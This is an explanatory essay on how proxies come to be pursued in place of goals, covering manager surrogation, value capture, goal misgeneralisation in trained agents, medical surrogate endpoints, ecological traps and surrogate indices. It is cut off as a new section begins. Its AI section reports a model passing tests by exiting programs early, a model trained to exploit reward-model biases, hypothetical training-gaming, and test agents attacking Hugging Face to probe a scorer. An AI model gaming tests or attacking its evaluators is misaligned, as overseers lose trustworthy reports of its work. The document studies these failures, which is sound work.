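Companies often turn a vague aim into something they can count. If the strategy is to satisfy customers, managers may receive a monthly score from a customer survey. They may then forget that the score only represents satisfaction and act as though it were satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the word "surrogation" for this in *Lost in Translation*. A manager who makes this mistake might spend the month's budget phoning the people who fill in surveys while a fault in the product drives other customers away.

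Choi and colleagues predicted that managers paid on a single measure of the strategy would surrogate more than managers paid on several, and their two experiments supported this. They draw their explanation from the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, who found that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager might answer "Did the survey score go up?" instead of "Are our customers satisfied?" Several measures may help because they sometimes conflict. If the survey score rises in a month when complaints also rise, a manager has to think about what the two numbers are supposed to show.

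Surrogation is hard to distinguish from self-interest in studies of pay. A manager with a bonus for the survey score may know its faults and raise it anyway. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, unintentionally illustrates the problem. Eighty people recruited online imagined that they ran a city's water treatment plant and picked one of nine ways to cut the cost of chemicals. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range but might lower its quality. Half the people received a fixed payment equivalent to $5 for the decision, and the other half received 20% of the plant's savings. The average choice on the nine-point scale was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, and Akinyele counts the higher number as more surrogation.

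But the bonus paid people directly for saving money, so they could have chosen the larger savings while remembering that the plant exists to supply safe water. Describing the city council as rigid or flexible made no reliable difference to their choices (6.03 against 5.58).

Better evidence comes from the seminar paper *Surrogation*, which reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or treat the measure as the real thing, even when their pay didn't depend on it. The paper also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. If so, surrogation saves mental effort, as a stored value does, but doesn't need a long history of reward.

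*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) tested whether managers surrogate less when they think harder about the strategy. Managers who took part in choosing the strategy surrogated less. Surprisingly, deliberating about it without making the choice did not reduce surrogation. Choi and colleagues conclude that taking part in the choice seems both necessary and sufficient to reduce the effect. Calling it necessary is a strong claim, given that paying managers on several measures also helps. Still, the result counts against the idea that managers surrogate because nobody has explained the strategy to them, since deliberation should then have helped.

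### When the person's own goal changes

A manager who surrogates has mistaken a measure for what it is meant to measure, and might thank a colleague for pointing this out. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more lasting change. A person whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over her reasoning about what to do. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about step counts, or joins a social network to talk to people and begins to write whatever gets the most approval.

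The difference between the two conditions shows when the means starts to harm the end. Suppose a doctor tells two walkers that 10,000 steps a day are damaging their knees. The walker who had only confused steps with health will rest. The other believes the doctor too, but still feels that a day without 10,000 steps is a failure, so she keeps walking or rests with regret. Correcting her beliefs isn't enough, because the count has become part of what she wants.

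Nguyen's main objection is that the person has handed over the work of deciding what matters. She can adjust values she develops herself to her own body, friendships and circumstances. A company designs a tracker's target for millions of people and has to choose something a wristband can detect. The loss can occur even if the number is accurate and nobody games it.

Yet many decisions would be impossible without a simple measure. A hospital deciding which of forty wards should get one more nurse can't compare everything each ward means by good care, but it can compare their infection rates. Neth gives the same reason for using proxies. Nguyen accepts much of this. He cites the historian Theodore Porter's argument that numbers are useful to large institutions because they leave out local context and so mean roughly the same thing to people who have never met. Nguyen also defends games, where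 players adopt a simple goal such as winning, care about it intensely for an evening and then put it aside.

So the reply justifies the hospital's use of infection rates, but it doesn't justify a nurse coming to think of her own work only in terms of them. She doesn't need a number that strangers can compare when she decides how to spend ten minutes with a frightened patient. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because a hospital that judges wards by infection rates will want its nurses to care about them.

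### Proxies that training finds by itself

Training can also leave a computer program pursuing a means as an end. Engineers choose the reward that guides a neural network's training, but they don't choose what the finished network will aim at, if it aims at anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to search through possible plans for those that rank highest by some internal standard. This standard, which the paper calls the mesa-objective, is the network's learned goal. Training preserves a learned goal if the goal produces well-rewarded behaviour in the training environment, whether or not it matches the reward.

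Suppose a program earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then lead to the same behaviour. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which of the two the program had learned.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a learned goal can be tied to the final goal, and use cleaning robots to illustrate them. One robot pursues the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping makes the floor clean, so this proxy helps to cause the goal. Another robot pursues the amount of dust in its bag. In training, the easiest way to fill the bag is to clean the floor, so here the pursuit of the goal brings about the proxy:

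$$\text{sweeping dusty floors} \rightarrow \text{clean floor} \qquad\qquad \text{cleaning the floor} \rightarrow \text{dust in the bag}$$

Both robots would do well in training, but they would go wrong in different ways. The sweeping robot might scatter its dust over the floor so that it could sweep it up again. The dust-collecting robot might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant to collect more. Guarding against one failure would do little to prevent the other. For example, a lid on the dust bag would stop the first robot from emptying it, but wouldn't stop the second from vacuuming up the soil.

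A robot can even clean well because of a false belief. In another example from the same paper, a robot wants to minimise the amount of stuff that exists and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. If it learned where the dirt goes, it would lose its reason to clean. A better causal model would therefore make this robot worse at serving the final goal, whereas we would expect it to help an agent with the right goal.

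### Why training might prefer a proxy

A proxy can save a network computing time when it acts, because training already did the search for what serves the final goal, much as natural selection did for evolved tastes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Engineers who penalise slow networks may therefore encourage proxies without meaning to.

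A proxy may also have a shorter description than the goal it stands for. Pain and the taste of food come straight from the senses, but early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or felt. A brain that pursued the spread of its genes would therefore have needed a built-in description of genes.

This argument is weaker than the one about computing time. In a varied environment, no single proxy works everywhere, so the network may need a long list of proxies plus rules for trading them off. The final goal could then be shorter to describe than the proxies. People's tastes already make a long list, and some of them, such as the wishes for status and for a faithful partner, involve complicated ideas about other people. More varied training also works better against proxies favored for being short to describe than against those favored for being fast to compute. With enough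 variety, a short but wrong goal will eventually produce a bad result, but a large store of ready-made responses may still be faster than working out consequences.

Means can also come to be pursued as ends because training is gradual. Most methods make many small changes to a network and keep those that help immediately. A cleaning robot has to learn how its movements affect dust, whether its goal is to remove dust or to make the room clean. Knowing how dust affects cleanliness becomes useful only after that. The robot might therefore learn to pursue dust removal first, and cleanliness later or never.

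Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training against every simpler alternative to a complicated goal is likely to be very difficult, though not impossible. If the shortest description of the final goal takes 20 binary digits, there are 1,048,575 shorter strings, and each extra digit doubles that number. This count slightly overstates the difficulty, because most of those strings would not describe anything that works in training, and a single new situation can rule out many goals at once.

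All of this was theoretical when it was published. Hubinger and colleagues warned that their comparison with evolution wouldn't hold up under intense scrutiny and was meant only to explain the idea.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Three years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the first demonstrations of the problem in trained agents, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

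During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. Without further training, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a failure of skill. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but we would have no reason to say that it was pursuing something else. Their formal definition requires a low reward in the new setting and, on average,

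$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the course of play. The left-hand side is the probability of that course if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. The right-hand side is the probability if it is a mere device following some fixed rule. The definition concerns behaviour, so an agent can meet it without searching through plans in the way that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

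More training on the same kind of level could not have helped, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on all of them. But the agent's goal improved greatly when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and it improved further with more. Such a small share may have been enough because even a slight difference in reward adds up over many thousands of levels. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it on half of the random levels, it loses 1% of its possible reward, or an average of 0.1 points per level, while an agent that pursues the coin avoids this loss.

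In a similar experiment, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training. When it appeared elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Adding a little variety to the training helped much less this time. The researchers trained further agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese, so it lost little reward. Whether a learner keeps relying on a proxy depends on how much reward it loses when the proxy and the goal disagree, as well as on how often they disagree.

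The clearest case of a means becoming an end involved an agent that earned a reward for each chest it opened, using up a key each time. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Marklund and colleagues warned that an assistant watching people might mistake a means for a pleasure in itself, and this agent made much the same mistake about its own reward.

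It can be hard to say which goal is the wrong one. In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and a person given the same experience might also have chosen the gem. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines.

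Different parts of an agent may learn different proxies. In the CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location.

### The one proxy that variety can't expose

The mouse and the coin collector were small networks that saw only a screen. Modern language models have read a great deal about how developers train and test language models, so scoring well is another possible goal for them.

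In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treat a system's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns that compete for influence. A pattern gains influence when it leads to actions that cause training to reinforce it. To predict a system's motivations, one therefore asks what would have caused a pattern to be selected. The designer's intentions matter only through their effect on that selection.

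A small example with invented figures shows how this could work. A programming assistant has two tendencies, one towards solving the user's problem and the other towards getting a high score. In each round of training, their relative influence changes in proportion to their average scores:

$$\frac{w_{\text{solve}}'}{w_{\text{score}}'} = \frac{w_{\text{solve}}}{w_{\text{score}}} \times \frac{\text{average score of solving}}{\text{average score of score-seeking}}$$

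Suppose that 5% of the automatic tests wrongly reject correct programs, but the score-seeking tendency still passes them all. Solving then has an average score of 0.95, and score-seeking has an average of 1. If the two start with equal influence, solving has about 36% as much influence as score-seeking after 20 rounds, and less than 1% as much after 100. If only 0.5% of the tests are faulty, the same decline takes about ten times as long. With perfect tests, the two stay equal because their average scores are the same.

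More varied training removes narrow proxies such as "go right" in CoinRun, but not score-seeking. Engineers can move the coin away from the wall so that going right no longer reliably reaches it, but they can't separate the score from the reward, because the score is what training reinforces. If they correct a faulty test, pursuing the score becomes the same as passing the corrected test. Varied training may even favour score-seeking, since an agent that looks for whatever earns points can adapt immediately when the task changes.

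A well-trained system won't necessarily pursue its score. Mallen and Shlegeris describe other patterns that training would also select. A system might want something else in the long run and seek a high score only so that training preserves its influence. Or it might have several narrower drives, like a person's appetites, that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Selection alone doesn't favour one pattern over another that scores equally well. The outcome then depends on which patterns the network starts with and which are easiest for training to find, and for these the model relies on uncertain arguments about simplicity and speed like those of Hubinger and colleagues.

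Experiments from 2025 show that language models can represent the score as something to pursue. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a model in training on programming tasks had learned to pass tests without solving the problem, for instance by making the program exit before the tests could run. It often wrote out this plan in its reasoning beforehand. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents about the biases of the reward models used in training, then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. Rewarded habits alone would not have extended to these new biases. But the researchers had set out to create such a model, so the experiment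 shows that a model can learn this goal but gives little evidence of how often that happens by accident.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

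An agent's interest in its scorer doesn't prove that the score is its final goal. A student who asks how an examiner awards marks may care only about the marks, may need them to become a doctor, or may be unsure what the question means. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to convince an agent that nobody is keeping score and then see what it does. This is hard to do with a system that knows a lot about testing.

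### Three explanations and their remedies

These cases don't all have the same cause, and the differences matter because a remedy for one may be useless for another.

| Why the agent keeps to the proxy | What should weaken the pursuit | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Past rewards have given the proxy a high stored value | Repeated experience of the proxy without the goal | Going for coffee by habit |
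| The proxy is easier to see and compare than the goal | Removing the measure, or adding others | Points for ice cream |
| The proxy and the goal always went together in training | Cases where the two disagree | CoinRun |

Stored value can't fully explain the ice cream experiment, because the students had never earned those points before. Experience with marks and money may have taught them that more points are usually better, but they knew what these points would buy. Salience fits better with the effect appearing at once, and with the finding that managers surrogate without being paid for it.

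Salience doesn't explain the CoinRun result. The coin was on the screen and the agent could have learned to recognise it, but it didn't need to, because running right always led to the coin in training. Something like salience may determine which proxy a network learns when several would work equally well, as when a network relied on colour rather than shape.

The explanations also differ about what happens once the proxy no longer leads to the goal. With a learning rate of 0.1, a stored value falls by more than half after seven disappointments, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. But it falls only if the agent notices them. A manager who sees a survey score every month, and learns only years later that customers have been leaving, may notice one or two disappointments in a career. The CoinRun agent could not learn from missing the coin, because its training had finished and its network no longer changed.

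A company can be in the same position as that agent without knowing it. If its survey score and its customers' loyalty have risen together for ten years, it can't tell from its records, or from what its managers sincerely report, which of the two they have been pursuing. It would learn more from one decision in which a manager had to accept a lower score to keep customers.

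## When does a proxy stop tracking the final goal?

A proxy can stop tracking the final goal even if nobody pursues the proxy unusually hard. An action can affect the goal by a route that bypasses the proxy, or the environment can change so that the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it once did. A manager who remembers exactly what a customer survey score is for can still be misled by it if the score stops moving with customers' satisfaction.

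### A better test result and a worse outcome

Suppose 40% of patients with a disease have a good result on a blood test. Without treatment, 90% of patients with a good result survive the next five years, and 80% of the others do, so overall survival is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 84%. A new drug raises the share of good results to 60%. Someone who judged the drug by the test would expect survival to rise to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86%.

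But suppose the drug also damages some patients' livers, which lowers survival by 15 points whatever the test result. Survival is then 71%, and the drug has made things 13 points worse:

$$\underbrace{0.20 \times 0.10}_{\text{through the test result}} \; - \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{bypassing it}} = -0.13$$

A 20-point change in the test result changes survival by only a tenth as much, so the benefit through the test result is two points. Any direct harm above two points would outweigh it.

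Among treated patients, the test still predicts survival, which is 75% with a good result and 65% without. Even if a trial gave the drug to half its patients and pooled all the records, patients with a good result would survive more often, by 81% to 74%. A doctor could keep using the test to identify the patients at greatest risk. The harm shows up only when someone compares the survival of treated and untreated patients.

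### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Something similar happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that, after a heart attack, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are a risk factor for cardiac death. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, and it seemed reasonable that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle whether suppression helped. There were also warning signs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report with a review, says that safety data from 1980 and 1985 linked one of the drugs, flecainide, to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people who already had heart disease.

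The trial began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, describes a preliminary period in which doctors tried the drugs openly to find patients who responded to them. Only those patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This was a favourable test for the proxy, because a drug had already suppressed irregular beats in everyone in the drug group.

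In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many were dying. After an average of ten months, the deaths were:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the same death totals, which amount to 8.3% of the patients on the drugs and 3.5% of those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial of a third drug, moricizine, continued until August 1991, when the organisers stopped it too because of excess deaths.

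If irregular beats were merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should not have affected survival. The simplest explanation for the extra deaths is that the drugs harmed the heart in a way that a count of irregular beats didn't measure. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that rhythm disturbances and interruptions of the heart's blood supply were about as common with the drugs as without them, but more often fatal with the drugs.

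Doctors can also read too much into a proxy's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* points out that the trial enrolled a narrow, high-risk group, whose members had at least six irregular beats an hour and had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. It argues that doctors extended the finding to many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. The trial showed that suppressing irregular beats was a bad guide to survival in one group of patients on particular drugs, and other groups need separate evidence.

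### What makes a surrogate valid?

Statisticians call an early or easy measurement that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. In 1989 Prentice proposed a standard for one: a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for assessing surrogates, sets out the conditions he used to make this precise. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture everything the treatment tells us about the outcome. Prentice wrote the second condition in terms of the risk of an event at each moment. For a single period it comes to

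$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

where $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. The blood test fails, because a patient with a good result has a 90% chance of survival without the drug and a 75% chance with it. But nobody could work out the 75% without following treated patients until some of them died, which is the wait that the surrogate was supposed to avoid.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) found in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that surrogates that meet several formal definitions can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. A treatment can improve the surrogate, and the surrogate can improve the true outcome, while the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They named this the surrogate paradox. Knowing the signs of the first two effects is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment helps or harms the true outcome.

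The paradox can occur even without a direct harm. Suppose that, of every 100 patients, a drug gives a good test result to 40 who would survive whatever their result, takes away the good result of 20 others who die without a good result, and changes nothing for the rest. The number of good results rises by 20, and a good result never hurts anybody, but the drug kills 20 people. The average effects are misleading because the drug improves the result only in people whose survival doesn't depend on it.

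VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox can arise in only three ways. The treatment may have an opposing effect on the outcome that bypasses the surrogate, it may improve the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't benefit from that improvement, or a hidden common cause may distort the surrogate's apparent effect on the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes can make a service's short-term engagement rise while its long-term retention falls, even if the treatment affects retention only through engagement.

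A small calculation with invented figures shows how. Half of a website's users are loyal and half are casual. In a given month, 80% of loyal users and 20% of casual users are very active. Loyalty keeps people subscribed, but being very active slightly tires them of the site:

| | Share who renew if very active | Share who renew if less active |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal users | 85% | 90% |
| Casual users | 45% | 50% |
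| Everyone together | 77% | 58% |

The company can't see who is loyal. Its records show only that very active users renew at a rate 19 percentage points higher than other users. It then sends reminders that make an extra 10% of loyal users and an extra 10% of the rest very active. It expects the renewal rate to rise by 1.9 points, but the rate falls by half a point.

Cancer researchers handle the same problem by asking two separate questions about a surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes whether patients who do well on the surrogate live longer from whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on survival. Answering the first question helps a doctor advise a patient, but a decision about a new treatment depends on the second, which researchers can answer only by comparing effects across treatments or trials.

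So far, early measurements close to the final outcome have tracked it well in some cases but not in others. Survival without a relapse has proved a good surrogate for overall survival when patients receive extra treatment after surgery for colon cancer, stomach cancer or melanoma. But in most advanced solid tumours that researchers have examined, neither tumour shrinkage nor the time before the disease gets worse was an acceptable surrogate.

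### When light no longer means water

In the drug examples, someone introduced a treatment that acted in an unforeseen way. A proxy can also fail when an agent behaves as it always has but its surroundings change. In what biologists call an ecological trap, a change in the environment leads animals to choose a habitat where they do worse than they would in others nearby.

Mayflies live only briefly as adults and have to lay their eggs on water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched them mate above a dry road near a mountain creek outside Budapest and lay their eggs on the road. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none survive on asphalt.

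To find out what attracted them, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road at dusk and counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening in May 1996, 530 landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. The sheets were equally warm, so temperature couldn't explain the difference, and smell was unlikely to because both plastics were the same material. In other trials, matt black cloth attracted hardly any mayflies, although it was about as dark as the black plastic.

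The black plastic stood out because it reflected horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Light reflected from water is often polarised this way. The degree of polarisation was 55% for the black plastic and 31% for dry asphalt, but under 10% for the white plastic, the foil and the matt cloths. When the researchers slowly carried the black sheet away, the swarm followed it, but the mayflies lost interest if the sheet was upright, which meant its reflected light was no longer horizontally polarised.

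Polarised light, like the sweetness of fruit, is only a by-product of something useful, and doesn't itself help eggs to hatch. As long as water was the only large surface near a creek that reflected light like this, a mayfly could ignore the difference between the light and the water. A road also reflects polarised light, but it has no water. An insect that understood where the light came from might have coped. Richens and Everitt's theorems on shifts describe this sort of case.

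Some insects find water by its polarised light, and some artificial surfaces attract them more strongly than water does. Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, report that light from natural water is about 30% to 80% polarised, while light from surfaces such as glass buildings, black cars and solar panels is about 80% to 100% polarised when viewed at the most favourable angle. Insects looking for water may lay their eggs on these surfaces even when water is nearby.

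### What makes a trap severe?

The damage depends on how common traps are, how attractive they are and how much they cost an animal that chooses one. If a share $p$ of the available places are traps, and each trap is $a$ times as attractive as a good place, then the share of animals that end up in traps is roughly

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)}$$

If one place in five is a trap and animals have no preference, 20% of them are caught. If traps are five times as attractive as other places, 56% are caught. This rises to 83% if half of all places are traps. Multiplying the share of animals caught by the share of offspring lost in a trap gives the total loss. Mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt lose all their offspring, but a bird that raises fewer chicks in farmland would lose a smaller share.

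Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, used a much fuller model, in which animals move between up to 50 patches of habitat of different sizes and quality. Hale and colleagues compared 2,688 simulated landscapes with and without traps. Traps cut the growth rate of the whole population by a median of 45%, and did the most damage when they were common, attractive and very harmful to fitness. Attractiveness affected how fast the population grew more than how long it was likely to last. In a few cases, traps helped the population. The model suggests that species with high natural fitness suffer most, perhaps because they have more fitness to lose.

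Hale and colleagues expect animals that check several signs of a good habitat to be safer, because a trap then has to match all of them. A mayfly that also required cool, moving water would not settle on a warm road. But each extra requirement would make the mayfly reject some usable water, and it has little time to keep looking.

### Can animals learn or evolve their way out?

Learning is of little use to an animal that gets only one try. Robertson and Horváth note that adult insects that lay eggs on an artificial surface typically die without another chance to reproduce. Hale and colleagues list poor learning ability among the factors that should make a species vulnerable, but their model doesn't include learning, so it can't show how much learning would help.

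Evolution has more chances to correct a misleading proxy, because insects that avoid a trap leave more offspring. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this at four places in western Mexico, from a nature reserve with no cars to a town with 257 cars. The researchers put out strongly polarising metal trays and other metal trays that were not strongly polarising, with and without water. If insects in the town had evolved to avoid artificial surfaces, they should have visited the polarising trays less than insects in the reserve did. The researchers found few significant differences.

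They offer several explanations. Selection may be weak, because a dragonfly that wastes an hour over a tray can still breed somewhere else. Or selection may already have happened, leaving species that avoid such surfaces. They cite city moths that fly towards lights less than other moths do. Dragonflies may also judge a site by its depth, temperature or smell before they settle.

We can't distinguish between these explanations from this experiment. None of the four most common species appeared at all four places, so differences between places are partly differences between species. The insects recorded were 130 males and 6 females, but only females choose where to lay eggs. The researchers also measured exposure to polarised light by a proxy, the number of cars in satellite pictures.

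Clearer evidence that tastes can evolve quickly comes from Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly in a meadow in Carson City, Nevada. It laid its eggs on a native plant until cattle ranching brought in a European plantain. Singer (2011), in *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom*, reports that field experiments in the 1970s showed strong selection for using the plantain, and that about 90% of the variation in the butterflies' egg-laying preference was heritable. The butterflies evolved complete dependence on the plantain. *A poison'd chalice tale* reports that the landowners then took that resource away and the local population died out, although its old host plant was still there.

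*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) reports that butterflies from outside the meadow, which fed only on the native plant, recolonised it in 2013 and 2014, bringing back the population's original preference. Fast evolution had kept the earlier butterflies' preference in line with their reproductive success for decades, but it also left them exposed when conditions changed faster than they could adapt.

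How stable a trap is also depends on how animals get their preferences. *Trapped by habitat choice*, an evolutionary experiment, argues that traps are very stable when preferences are inherited genetically, and less stable when young animals come to prefer whatever habitat they grow up in. In the second case, a few parents end up in the good habitat by mistake, which helps the population escape. Their young learn to prefer that habitat, and because more of them survive, the preference spreads.

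### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Companies and governments can't wait decades for every result, so economists have looked for ways to use surrogates more safely. In 2019 Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the surrogate index, which combines many early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. An analyst first uses older records to learn how the late outcome $Y$ depends on the early measurements $S$ and on people's background characteristics $X$:

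$$\mu(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X]$$

The analyst then computes $\mu$ for everyone in a new experiment as soon as the early measurements are in. The estimated effect is the average $\mu$ among treated people minus the average $\mu$ among untreated people.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this. First, the experiment must assign treatment effectively at random among people with the same background. Second, once we know the early measurements, also knowing the treatment must not help us predict the late outcome, which is Prentice's condition again. Third, the late outcome must depend on the early measurements in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. Mayflies on a road violate the third assumption, because the same light no longer predicts the same fate for their eggs.

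With only the blood test, the index again wrongly predicts a gain of two points. Suppose the harm comes from liver damage, which affects 30% of treated patients and lowers their chance of survival by 50 points. Suppose also that an early test detects the damage. If the old records include patients with liver damage from other causes, the index can learn the 50-point drop from them. It then predicts 86% − 0.3 × 50% = 71%, which is correct. More early measurements make the index less likely to miss an effect, but someone has to think of measuring the liver, and damage from the drug has to be as dangerous as damage from other causes.

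Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. Employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors about a third smaller. The estimate is more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment that have nothing to do with the training.

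A company can make the same check on its customers. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's predictions with 18 months of actual revenue. From the second month on, the two estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable. Choosing whom to treat by the index detectably beat the company's existing practice, but choosing by revenue from the first one to six months alone did not. So early revenue helped predict later revenue but was a poor goal on its own.

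### Learning from past experiments

Many online companies have run hundreds of experiments and recorded how each change affected both the early measures and the final goal. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses such records to find the weighted combination of early measures that works best as a proxy in future experiments. These records are better evidence than a correlation across users because they show what happened when the company changed something.

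Even so, the raw history exaggerates how good a proxy is. Suppose a hundred changes had no effect at all. In some of those experiments, chance would have put more enthusiastic users in the group that saw the change, and both their clicks and their renewals would have looked higher. Measured effects on the two would then rise and fall together although the changes did nothing. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) therefore relies on the relation between the true effects, with this shared noise removed. (A "north star" is a company's measure of the final goal, such as how many customers stay.)

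That paper also asks what to do when an experiment measures both the proxy and the north star. Its answer is to blend them. In a simplified version, let $v$ be the variance of the errors made by predicting from the proxy, and $\sigma^2/n$ the variance of a direct measurement on $n$ users. If the errors are independent, the direct measurement should get a weight of

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2/n}$$

Suppose predictions from the proxy typically miss by one point and the direct measurement by three. The direct measurement then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. With a hundred times as many users, it would miss by only 0.3 points and get a weight of 0.92. Rayo and Robson's animal weighed nature's estimate against its own in the same way. A company with an excellent proxy may do better to run many small experiments, but one with a poor proxy needs fewer, larger ones.

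Companies often estimate a long-run effect crudely, by taking the short-run effect on the same measure and perhaps multiplying it by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies judge long-run effects, describes this method as the "autosurrogate". It will mislead a company whose new design attracts clicks in its first week only because it is new.

Past experiments are a good guide only to changes like the ones they tested. A company that has tested a hundred button colours knows little about what daily reminders will do, and a proxy that worked for several drugs can fail for the next if that drug harms patients in a new way.

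### Which checks need the final outcome?

Some weaknesses of a proxy show up in ordinary records, but others show up only in an experiment that runs until the final outcome is known.

| Question about the blood test | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do patients with a good result survive more often? | Ordinary records of results and survival |
| Has that relation changed? | Recent records of results and survival |
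| Does the drug improve the result? | A short experiment that measures only the result |
| Do effects on the result usually predict effects on survival? | Many past experiments that measured both |
| Does this drug affect survival in ways the result misses? | An experiment with this drug that measures survival |

An experiment of the last kind does not have to be enormous. By the usual standards of a scientific test, the formula that gave 3,800 trials for births gives about 95 patients per group to show that the drug improves the blood test. It gives about 5,000 per group to confirm the hoped-for rise in survival from 84% to 86%, but only about 160 per group to detect the actual fall to 71%. A trial far too small to confirm the benefit could therefore still reveal the harm, provided it ran long enough for the harm to appear.

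## What happens when a proxy is pursued hard?

A proxy that tracks its goal well in ordinary use can still fail once an agent becomes good at raising it. This can happen even without a harmful drug or a change in the environment, because an agent that puts all its resources into raising the proxy takes them away from other things.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a person who cares about $L$ features of the world but gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of them. The person prefers more of every feature, but increasing any of them uses up limited resources. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

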